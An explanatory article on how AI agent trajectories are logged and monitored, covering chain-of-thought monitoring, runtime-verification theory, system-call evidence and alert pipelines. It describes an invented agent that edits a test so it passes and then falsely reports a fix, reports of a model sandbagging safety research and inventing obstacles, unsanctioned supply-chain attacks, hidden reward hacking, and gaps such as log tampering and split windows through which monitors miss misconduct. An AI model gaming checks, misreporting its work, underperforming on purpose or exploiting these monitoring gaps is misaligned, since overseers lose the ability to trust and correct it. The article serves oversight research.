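# Monitorability of AI agent trajectories, and how monitoring differs from evaluation and interpretability

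## What a trajectory is and what makes it monitorable

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or browse the web. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A trajectory is the ordered record of one such run. Monitorability is, roughly, how well someone reading that record can tell what the agent did and whether it was acceptable.

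Monitorability matters more as agents do more on their own. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of tools that let agents act directly (edit files, run code, execute financial transactions) rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

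### The agent loop and its record

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness, that runs a loop. The software gives the model instructions and a list of the tools it may call, and the model writes some text. If that text contains a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format to run a command or open a file, the software carries it out, appends the result to everything that came before, and feeds the whole back to the model, which writes again. The loop usually ends when the model writes a message without a tool call.

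The trajectory grows in the same order, starting with the instructions, which are usually the developer's standing rules followed by the user's request. Each pass through the loop then adds the model's reasoning, any message to the user, the tool call and the tool's result. The last entry is the final answer. The reasoning is present only if the model is a reasoning model, which writes text for itself, called the chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. When several agents work together, their messages to one another also belong in the trajectory.

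Long runs complicate this because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). An agent that works for hours will periodically summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. Anyone who reads only the latest window sees the agent's summary of the early steps instead of the steps themselves. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an OpenAI monitoring system in which an investigating agent reconstructs the order of events from the available transcripts across context windows.

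A trajectory excludes the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between reading its input and writing its output. It also excludes any effects on the world that do not appear in a tool result.

### One run, read three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on which entries of a trajectory a reader sees. An online shop charges 25% tax and rounds halves up. The tax on an item priced at 10.70 is 2.675, which should become 2.68. The shop's code returns 2.67 because the computer stores 2.675 as a binary fraction slightly below its true value. One of the program's twelve tests therefore fails, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent's trajectory follows.

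1. Instructions: the standing rules describe the code and the tools, and the developer asks the agent to make the failing test pass.
2. Tool call and result: the agent runs the tests. Eleven pass. The twelfth expected 2.68 and got 2.67.
3. Tool call and result: the agent opens the file that contains the tax function.
4. Chain of thought: the agent writes that the error comes from the way the program stores prices, that a proper repair would mean changing the number type throughout the module, and that it would be quicker to change the expected value in the test, since the developer only wants to see it pass.
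5. Tool call and result: the agent opens the test file and replaces 2.68 with 2.67.
6. Tool call and result: the agent runs the tests again, and all twelve pass.
7. Final answer: the agent reports that it has fixed the rounding problem and that all twelve tests pass.

A reader who has only the final answer can easily check only the half of it that is true. Anyone who reruns the tests will get twelve passes, because the twelfth now checks for the wrong number. A lot of real review works much like this. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who found that agents submit their own explanations with code for review and that reviewers tend to accept the intent stated there. The analysis also describes a slower problem, in which tests written by agents accumulate and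 become the standard for later work. In this example, the shop's next reviewer would inherit a test that certifies 2.67. Developers look for half-true reports like this one before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists an evaluation of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them from finishing a task.

A reader who also has the tool calls and their results can tell that the report is false, because the agent changed the expected value and not the tax function. But the calls don't show why the agent did this. An agent that honestly believed 2.68 was a typo could have made the same calls in the same order. The reason matters to the developer, who would respond to an honest mistake by writing clearer instructions and to a deliberate shortcut by rechecking everything else the agent had touched.

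The chain of thought distinguishes the two cases, because step 4 contains the correct diagnosis, the proper repair and the decision to avoid that repair. The reasoning of real models is often this explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models that exploited a flaw in their reward or sabotaged a task wrote things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

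But the agent didn't have to write step 4. Changing one number in one file takes hardly any deliberation, and a model could do it without writing any reasoning. Someone reading the chain of thought would then know no more than someone reading only the actions.

### Why anyone expects the reasoning to be there

Korbak and Balesni's July 2025 position paper is about when entries like step 4 will appear and how long models will keep producing them. Its 41 authors came from universities, safety organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, competitors that seldom publish together. They called the readable chain of thought a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

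Their argument starts with how models are trained. Before reasoning models, people got a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to think step by step, and the result was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the chatbot wrote. In the simplest way of training a reasoning model, developers reward only the final answer and leave the reasoning unsupervised, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

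*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) also gives two reasons to expect the relevant reasoning to appear in the text. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. Information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. A chain of dependent steps longer than the stack is deep must therefore pass through the written text at some point. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The paper adds that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning even when instructed to do so.

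Necessity is a much stronger ground than propensity. It rests on the architecture, which means the text must carry some of the reasoning. But the incriminating part might still happen in the activations, and a model could in principle use words in senses that no human reader would recognise. Propensity is only a habit, and the tax example depends on it, as would any harmful act that is simple to carry out. Korbak and colleagues accept this. They think that many of the gravest risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, need planning that has to be written down, but they leave open whether the most serious harms in general do. They also warn that a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not require reasoning. Korbak replies to sceptics that studies of misleading reasoning rely too heavily on easy tasks, where the model could do without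 the text and what it writes is merely performative. That is a fair point about hard tasks, but it doesn't apply to easy ones, such as making a one-line edit to a test.

"Fragile" refers to four ways the text could stop being informative. More reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make the reasoning drift away from legible English. Developers could train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Training the final answer could also change the reasoning, since largely the same network writes both. Finally, developers could adopt architectures that reason in vectors without needing to put thoughts into words. The paper recommends that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy.

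It allowed that supervising a model's reasoning might improve safety by more than the resulting loss of visibility reduces it, so it did not ask them to protect the chain of thought in every case. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, makes the same allowance. It also calls the opportunity to monitor fragile, and names commercial as well as technical pressures that could end it. By the end of 2026 there was evidence that this worry was justified. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing frontier models before release, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

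### Three definitions

Korbak and colleagues use "CoT monitor" to mean an automated system that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. They suggest that one way to measure monitorability directly is to put agents in test environments and see how well such monitors catch them misbehaving.

Five months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the company's research by Guan and colleagues, defined monitorability more generally, as how well a monitor can "predict properties of interest" about what an agent does. The property need not be bad; it might be whether the agent relied on a particular hint, or which of several routes it took to a solution. The monitor could work from the agent's chain of thought, actions, outputs or activations.

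The broadest definition comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. Its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, its outputs and "other available evidence". An earlier UK AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), suggests how much that last phrase could cover. Based partly on 25 expert interviews, it examined five sources of oversight signal: behaviour, chain-of-thought reasoning, the model's internals, its memory architecture, and training for honesty.

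For the shop's agent, the position paper applies mostly to step 4, while OpenAI's formula covers every step. Under the primer, evidence could also come from outside the trajectory, for example from a classifier that reads the model's activations or from the file history showing who set the expected value to 2.68 and why.

The Institute's wording varies. On the day the primer appeared, Taylor and colleagues called an agent monitorable to the extent that it "can be caught when it does something undesirable", and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise referred to the extent to which monitors can catch a system. Catching is narrower than telling, since a monitor that flags every run catches every offence without providing any information. Definitions that use "predict" or "tell" already require the monitor to separate bad runs from good ones, but a definition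 that uses "catch" needs an added condition about false alarms. How strict that condition should be depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues observe that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try the step again takes few resources.

The narrower wording is also hard to apply to well-behaved agents. If a model rarely misbehaves in tests, a monitor has little misbehavior to catch, which leaves little to measure. OpenAI expects this problem and proposes testing for harmless properties in that case, but concedes that nobody knows how well those tests predict real failures.

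For most purposes, monitorability can be defined as how reliably a monitor can determine, from the evidence available to it, whether an agent's behaviour has a given property. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a classifier, another language model or a person.

### A score belongs to a pair

OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property because it depends on both the monitor and the agent. The formulation above also includes the property being monitored and the evidence used, and changing any of the four can change the result.

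Whether a trajectory is monitorable depends partly on the monitor. A rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent deletes a test would not flag the shop's trajectory, because the agent deleted nothing. A language model that compares the final answer with the list of changed files would probably notice that the supposed repair never touched the tax function. The same model would be useless if it couldn't see the file changes and the agent made the same edit without writing any reasoning. The property being monitored matters just as much. The actions clearly show whether the agent edited a test file, but they don't show whether it believed the test was wrong, and perhaps nothing would.

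OpenAI varied these terms one at a time in its experiments. It kept GPT-5 Thinking as the agent and changed the monitor, and found that larger, more capable models were generally better monitors. With o4-mini as the agent, it showed the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and answer, or everything. Letting the monitor think longer improved its verdicts faster when it could see the chain of thought. Results also depended on the property being monitored. OpenAI's models were generally very monitorable, but they scored very low on a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

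A claim that a model is monitorable is incomplete on its own, like calling a text readable without saying by whom. If a model's score falls between versions, the agent may be writing less, or the monitor may no longer suit it. Comparing two agents is informative only if the other three terms stay the same. The agent's attitude to being watched also matters. Korbak and colleagues point out that most of the risk may lie in cases where the agent, or a person attacking through it, is trying to get past the monitor. Scores from agents that were not trying to do this are weak evidence about those cases.

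### Logging, monitoring and monitorability

An organisation can have logging, monitoring or monitorability without the other two, though the three are easily confused. Logging means that the data exist, monitoring means that a person or a program reads them, and monitorability concerns whether reading them would give the right answer.

Logging is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. Storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive, and other companies hold some of the data and do not share it. Reading the logs adds to the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen note Anthropic's finding that classifiers that check a model's outputs in real time can add over 20% to the cost of running it.

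The system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 is an example of monitoring. According to NDTV Profit, an AI reviewer goes through an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action. Such a reviewer could be running and still miss those signs. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) therefore want outside evaluators inside AI companies to test coverage and capability separately. Coverage means that monitors run wherever a company uses agents internally, and capability means that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control if there were one.

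The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. If the shop kept no record of step 5, it needs better logs. If it kept the record and nobody opened it, it needs a monitor. If the agent never wrote down its reasons, more storage and more reviewers will not recover them, and the fix has to come from whoever trains or chooses the model.

The word "monitorability" is used mainly by AI laboratories, their industry body and government institutes. Companies that sell to AI developers use it occasionally. *Do AI models want to be watched?* (Golchin, 2026), written for the data company Labelbox, sets out to measure a "monitorability disposition" in reasoning models. Firms that sell software for running agents more often speak of observability, an engineering term for collecting logs, metrics and traces (timed records of each operation) from which someone can infer the state of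 a system. In the shop's case, such software could show when the agent edited the test file, how long the edit took and what it cost, but someone would still have to judge whether the edit was a cheat.

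## Which properties can be read from a trajectory

Someone reviewing a trajectory may want to know whether the agent deleted a file, whether it had permission to, why it did so, and whether a backup survives. The reviewer can usually tell from the tool calls whether the agent deleted the file, but needs different evidence for the other questions. The table groups properties by the evidence needed to determine them.

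| Property | Evidence that settles it | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded event | The tool call and its result | The agent deleted a file | Counting a call that failed as a deletion |
| A breach of a rule or scope | The tool calls, plus the rule | The agent queried a customer database that its task did not cover | Judging by how alarming the command looks, without checking the agent's permissions |
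| A motive, or reliance on a hint | Usually the reasoning text | The agent chose an answer because the prompt hinted at it | Taking silence in the reasoning as proof that the hint played no part |
| An effect in the world | Records from outside the run | A supplier received a payment | Treating the payment tool's "accepted" message as proof that the money arrived |
| An omission | A list of what should have happened, plus a complete log | The agent never warned a customer about a price rise | Assuming that whatever is missing from the log did not happen |
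| A pattern across runs or agents | Many trajectories, read together | An agent rejects applicants from one district more often than others | Clearing each run separately because each rejection looks reasonable |

A single act can raise several of these questions. In the test-editing example, anyone can look up the edit in the trajectory, but calling it cheating is a claim about the agent's motive.

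Rule violations can be hard to identify from a trajectory because the rules are often not in it. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) in simulations. A security firm might run the same commands with its client's consent, so a monitor without the terms of the exercise has to guess whether the attacks were allowed. Many rules are also unwritten. A developer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass seldom adds that it mustn't edit the test. The monitor then has to infer what the developer would have accepted, and careful reviewers may disagree.

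Establishing an agent's motive can require a separate investigation even when its actions are known. During a routine cyber evaluation, UK AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, and on 23 October 2026 it published a further study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Reasoning text helps answer such questions. OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, the ICML 2026 version of this research, reports the same advantage in practical settings. Investigators can also test whether an agent relied on a hint by running it again without the hint and seeing whether its answer changes. This test relies on new evidence from the second run, so someone who has only the original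 trajectory can't use it.

A pattern across many runs can be impossible to see in any single one. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which nobody could have learned from reading one run. When agents act together, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, each agent's record may contain only part of the plan.

Omissions are hardest to confirm while the agent is still working, because it may still take the missing step. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed, and they have defined precisely when a monitor can reach a verdict.

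### When a verdict is possible

In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor checks a program's behaviour against a precisely stated property, either while the program runs or afterwards from a recording. The monitor has only a finite record, but many properties concern everything the program will ever do. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore give the monitor three possible verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the record would satisfy the property, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

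A good prefix is a finite record that guarantees the property, and a bad prefix is one that rules it out. An ugly prefix is one that no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad prefix. Under the usual definition, as stated in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010), a property is monitorable if every finite record *u* has a finite continuation *v* such that *u* followed by *v* is either good or bad. This means the property has no ugly prefixes, so it is always possible to reach a verdict.

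A safety property requires that something bad never happens. One example is the rule that an agent never writes outside its project folder. Once a record contains an outside write, it is a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. Until then the record is inconclusive, however long it is, because the next step could be a breach. A monitor can therefore report a violation when it happens, but it can never confirm that the agent will always comply. The property is still monitorable, because after any clean record an outside write would settle it.

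By contrast, the rule that every request eventually gets an answer is not monitorable. Suppose the record shows three requests and two answers. The agent may answer the third and receive no more, which would keep the rule, or it may never answer, which would break it. Both futures remain possible after any finite record, so no record is good or bad. Bauer uses this example, and *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about "Every request is acknowledged".

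Adding a deadline makes violations of the rule detectable. "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property because it becomes false as soon as ten steps pass without an answer. Even without a deadline, once an agent has stopped for good, a reader can see which requests have no answer. The difficulty remains for agents that someone monitors live, that run indefinitely, or that a user may resume later.

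The definition is often credited to Pnueli and Zaks, who gave the first formal account in 2006. Their version was narrower, as Bauer explains, because it called a property monitorable relative to one given finite record. Later researchers extended the condition to every finite record. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that shows the difference. In agent terms, suppose a rule requires an agent either to run the tests at its second step or to run them infinitely many times. Before the run starts, the rule is worth monitoring because running the tests at step two would satisfy it. If the agent does something else at step two, it can satisfy the rule only by running the tests infinitely many times, which no finite record can confirm or refute. The property is therefore monitorable relative to the empty record but not under the later definition.

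*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) found no generally accepted definition of monitorability and arranged the existing ones by what they guarantee. The lowest level requires only that a monitor is never wrong. Every property meets this requirement, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. A higher level requires that the monitor can reach a verdict on at least one possible run. The level above that, which corresponds to the usual definition, requires that it can always reach a verdict from any point in a run. Stronger levels require the monitor to catch every violation, or to confirm every success.

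If runs may stop at any point and verdicts are final, no monitor can do both for any property worth checking. Such a monitor would have to give a verdict on the empty record, before the agent had done anything, and that verdict would stand whatever the agent did next.

Under the usual definition, a property can be monitorable even if some of its violations are undetectable. One example, adapted from Aceto and colleagues, is the rule that an agent never deletes a test and eventually files a report. This rule counts as monitorable because a deletion at any point would prove a violation. But an agent that deletes nothing and never files the report also breaks the rule, and no monitor watching it live could ever detect that violation.

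The same idea extends to patterns across runs. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) describes definitions in which the monitor observes a finite set of records and may wait for more records as well as longer ones. For example, a rule could require an agent to behave the same whether or not it believes someone is watching. Only a comparison of at least two runs can show that the agent broke this rule. For language models, the comparison has to be statistical because the same model often acts differently when given the same instructions twice.

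### Why motive falls outside the theory

In this theory, a property is a set of sequences of events, so two runs with the same events in the same order either both have the property or both lack it. Motive can differ between such runs, since an honest mistake and a deliberate shortcut can leave identical tool calls, as in the test-editing example. "Edited the test to avoid the real repair" is therefore not a property of the sequence, and the question of whether a longer sequence would settle it doesn't arise.

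The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) come closer, with a version of the theory that defines monitorability for an observer who sees only some of what a system does. The observer reaches a verdict when the observations and a model of the system together leave only one possible answer. Applying this definition to motive would mean treating motive as a hidden part of the system's state. To work out which hidden states fit the observations, the observer would need a formal model of everything the system could do, and nobody has such a model of what leads a language model to act.

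Adding the chain of thought to the record gives the monitor more events to check, but these events show only what the agent wrote. A monitor can check whether the agent wrote that changing the test would be quicker, but it has to infer whether the agent changed the test for that reason, and the inference may be wrong because the text is incomplete or misleading. Aceto and colleagues require that a monitor's verdicts never be wrong. A monitor that judges motive can't meet that requirement and can only be more or less accurate, which is why AI researchers estimate monitorability from error rates, whereas researchers in runtime verification prove it from definitions.

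### Reasoning that does not reach the reader

A monitor needs a complete record even for properties that the theory handles well, but trajectories are often incomplete. For example, the agent may never write down some of its reasoning.

A provider may also withhold the reasoning text and give its customer only a summary. Several thousand words of reasoning might be reduced to a paragraph that describes the approach but leaves out the one sentence in which the agent decided to edit the test. The customer can't tell whether the agent never wrote such a sentence or the summary omitted it. A suspicious remark in a summary is still worth following up, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well than it would be in the raw text. A fluent summary can also hide that the original had become hard to read, one of the changes safety researchers most want to notice.

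Access to the raw text varies by provider and by model. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its models with three from other companies that gave access to their full chain of thought: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. That list may be out of date, and a company can return full reasoning for one model and a summary for the next, so a customer who needs raw reasoning should check the terms for the exact model and version. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines receives every token it writes.

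A provider that sends out summaries can still run its own monitors on the original text. The customer knows what the agent was supposed to do and which databases were off limits, but may have only the tool calls and a summary to monitor.

### Actions that the log leaves out

Gaps in the record of actions are easier to overlook because the log looks complete. Once an agent has summarised its early steps, the original record of them survives only if the software stores it separately from what it feeds back to the model. Tool results may also be missing because a command timed out or the software kept only the first part of a long output. If the missing part contained a warning, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent ignored the warning or never received it. If the log stores the full output but not the shortened version the agent saw, the agent will appear to have ignored a warning it never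 received.

The largest gap is between a tool call and what the tool then does. An agent may run a build script with one command and get back only the word "done", even though the script wrote to twenty files, some of them outside the project folder. A rule against writing outside that folder is a standard example of a safety property, but a monitor that receives only the command cannot enforce it.

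*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an attack the ordinary record misses. The researchers collected 4,047 sessions of an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, some benign and some under attack. The attacks used tampered third-party tools, instructions planted in files, web pages or the agent's stored memory, and harmful requests that users hid inside innocent tasks.

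Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment on the host computer. A tracing program recorded the container's system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system's core, or kernel, to open files, start other programs or use the network. Sessions averaged about 3,500 system calls. The researchers also kept the transcript, the user's prompt and the list of available tools, which together form the application-level record.

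They then tested ten detectors on the application-level record, on the system calls, and on both together. The detectors ranged from decision-tree methods using counts and ratios to language models given a text version of the evidence. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious session above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the harder test, the detector had to recognise a family of attacks absent from its training data and examples.

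In that test, all ten detectors did better with the system calls alone (0.725 to 0.922) than with the application-level record alone (0.633 to 0.722), and seven did best with both. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, scored 0.703 with the application-level record, 0.750 with the system calls and 0.850 with both. The highest score, 0.922, came from a small Llama model that the researchers trained only on system calls. The version they trained on both kinds of evidence scored 0.791.

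With the application-level record alone, XGBoost scored 0.922 on familiar attacks but only 0.703 on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who tests a trajectory monitor only on the kinds of attack it has already seen will therefore overestimate how well it works. Operating-system evidence also needs a suitable detector. Falco, a widely used open-source set of security rules for servers, scored only 0.572 on unfamiliar attacks.

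Which record helps most depends on the attack. The table gives average scores across the ten detectors on familiar attacks, from King and colleagues.

| Attack | Application-level record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
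| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When a tampered tool copies secrets into a log file, the operating system's records show the reading and copying, but the transcript shows only a user asking for ordinary work and getting it. Planted references are visible in the transcript but leave nothing unusual in the operating system's records, because the attack changes only text. Some attacks leave no sign in either record, such as false content inside a tool's reply, or a message hidden in the timing of calls or in blank spaces.

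The scores probably overstate how well both kinds of evidence reveal attacks. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if their sensors had captured the attack's effect, so an attack that left no trace did not count as a miss. To check how much this mattered, they added sessions in which the agent had used the poisoned material but the expected effect had not appeared. The scores of the trained detectors they retested fell by at most 0.045.

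A detector can also rely on incidental features of the software around the agent. On 592 sessions with a different model and harness, three of the four detectors tested stayed above 0.84, but the fourth fell to 0.662. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the original harness always created and the new one often did not.

System calls reveal little about motive, since a call that opens a credentials file looks the same whatever the reason for it. The attackers in the study were outsiders or malicious users, so the results show what tools and planted instructions can hide from a transcript but provide little evidence about an agent that misbehaves on its own. System calls also do not prove effects in the world. The researchers diverted all outgoing traffic to a decoy for safety, so the trace lists successful connections to addresses that cannot receive anything.

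Finally, reading a trajectory requires knowing which events belong to which agent. King and colleagues used containers to keep events separate. They ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and found no event in the wrong log. Their method does not cover agents that run inside a code editor, or directly on a shared machine, where the agent's file operations mix with everyone else's.

### Logs that the agent can alter

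A complete log is of little use if the agent can edit it. Coding agents often have the same permissions as the user who started them. If the log is in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can delete a line and make it look as if the action never happened. In King and colleagues' results, detectors that had only the application-level record did little better than chance at spotting a poisoned audit log, while the poisoning was clearly visible in the system calls. The comparison includes only 11 malicious sessions, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect if the tampering happens below the level of the transcript.

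An agent may still be able to tamper with a sensor that runs at the operating-system level. The tracing program in the study ran inside the same container as the agent, with a permission that would in principle have let a malicious agent interfere with it. The trace would have recorded an attempt to interfere, but the detectors did not use that signal, and King and colleagues assumed throughout that the sensor was working.

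A safer arrangement sends each entry immediately to a machine where the agent has no account. Numbering the entries, or including in each one a code computed from the previous entry, makes later deletions or changes detectable. These measures protect the entries the log received, but they don't help if the sensor never recorded an action. An intact log can also contain a false account, because the agent writes its own reasoning and final report, while the harness records the tool calls and the tools supply the results.

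## How a monitor turns a trajectory into an alert

A company that runs many agents produces more trajectories than its staff can read, and having a strong language model read each one closely is expensive. Monitoring systems therefore work in stages. The early stages check every trajectory cheaply, later stages examine the remaining ones more thoroughly, and people review only the few left at the end. The table shows a typical sequence, though real systems merge or skip some stages.

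| Stage | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Events from the agent's software | A stored, ordered record | Some runs never reach the monitor |
| Division | The record | Windows short enough to review | Related evidence lands in different windows |
| Cheap screening | Each window | A shortlist for closer review | Nothing later looks at a window the screen missed |
| Language-model reviewer | A window, the agent's instructions and written criteria | A verdict with reasons | The reviewer accepts the agent's justification, or the criteria don't cover the behaviour |
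| Score and threshold | The verdict as a number | An alert, or none | Staff raise the threshold to cut false alarms and lose real cases |
| Escalation | The alert | A case file and a person to handle it | The alert arrives late, or when nobody is on duty |
| Human decision | The case file | A dismissal, a further inquiry or a stop | The person sees the problem and underrates it |

### One run through the stages

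Suppose the firm that maintains the shop's software was monitoring its coding agents when one of them changed the expected value in a failing test instead of repairing the tax function. While an agent works, the software around it copies each entry in its trajectory to the monitor's store. Single entries can go missing at this point, and so can whole runs, for example when a developer starts an agent through a tool that isn't connected to the monitor.

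Companies may not know how often that happens. OpenAI has said that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, Help Net Security reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the company's monitoring in the summer of 2026. It estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on models that match or exceed GPT-5.5 qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Both figures may be accurate because they cover different traffic, but only METR's came from outside the company. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

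The shop's run has seven entries and fits in one window, but a run with several hundred would have to be split. If the shop's run were split just after step 4, the first window would contain a plan to edit the test but no edit, and the second would contain an edit with no stated reason, followed by a confident report. Each window would look less suspicious than the whole run. Designers can overlap the windows or carry a summary of each one into the next, but a reviewer who relies on a summary can miss what it left out.

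For screening, the firm might use a rule that flags every edit to a test file. The rule would catch this run along with many honest ones, since developers often have good reasons to change tests. These false alarms are tolerable because each one only triggers another automated review, whereas a run the rule misses usually gets no further review. Another option is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, probes cost orders of magnitude less than language-model classifiers, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that run probes first. Those systems look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules, so they guard against misuse by users more than misbehavior by agents.

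The reviewer receives the window, the developer's request and a set of written criteria. If it is told only to look for anything suspicious, it has to guess what the firm cares about. A more useful criterion is whether the agent changed a check instead of the thing being checked, and whether its final report disclosed this. Given this criterion, a competent model should flag steps 4, 5 and 7.

Criteria cover only what somebody thought to write down, and some misconduct leaves little for a reviewer to quote. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, discusses a case that OpenAI reported about its own model. Researchers noticed that on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform,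 and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. A reviewer who reads one session at a time cannot see that gap. It remains unclear whether Astra was holding back on purpose.

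Suppose the reviewer gives the shop's run 70 out of 100. If the firm sends alerts at 60, somebody hears about the edit, and if it sends them at 80, nobody does. The choice often comes down to staffing. If 200 windows a day score above 60 and 20 score above 80, a team that can read 20 cases properly will choose 80, and the shop will keep a test that certifies the wrong tax. (How to estimate the errors at each threshold is a question for the measurement of monitorability.)

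If an alert contains only a number and a link, its recipient has to investigate from scratch. Escalation therefore usually involves a slower and more expensive investigation, in which an analyst or another model checks things like the test file's history and whether the developer had allowed changes to it. The person who receives the result may restore 2.68, reject the agent's change and recheck its other work. They may also close the case after reading that the agent has fixed the rounding problem and seeing twelve passing tests.

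### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

The firm could have run its monitor at step 5, before the software carried out the edit. This would have been a blocking (synchronous) check, in which the software holds the tool call until the monitor approves it. In an asynchronous review, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the monitor reads what it has already done, either during the run or after it.

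| | Check before the action | Review during the run | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | Every checked action waits | None | None |
| Earliest response | Before the action | Usually minutes later | Hours or days later |
| Cost of a false alarm | Stops legitimate work | Review time, sometimes a needless pause | Review time |
| What it can still prevent | The action itself | The agent's next steps | Repetition, and harm that takes time to develop |
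| Evidence available | Everything before the action | Results so far | The whole run |

If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each one waits five seconds for a check, the run takes nearly 17 minutes longer. The firm also pays for 200 checks, most of them on harmless actions such as opening a file. It makes more sense to make only the calls that would be hard to undo wait for a check. A reviewer can reverse an edit to a test any time before the software ships, so later review is good enough. A payment, an email or a leaked password needs a check beforehand, because the money or the secret will be gone by the time a reviewer objects.

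Reviewing the trajectory later does provide more evidence. A blocking monitor could have flagged the edit at step 5 but not the false report, because the agent had not yet told the developer that it had fixed the rounding problem.

Another reason to keep monitoring apart from training is that a model may learn to hide misconduct if its reward falls whenever its reasoning reveals some. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. According to NDTV Profit, the company therefore leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training. Because review is asynchronous, training needn't wait for each investigation to finish.

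AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that, when OpenAI described an earlier monitor built on GPT-5.4, it planned to move towards stopping high-risk actions before they run. The October 2026 system is still asynchronous, but some critical alerts automatically pause the affected workload during an investigation. The pause can't undo the action that raised the alert, but it can prevent the next one without delaying every harmless call.

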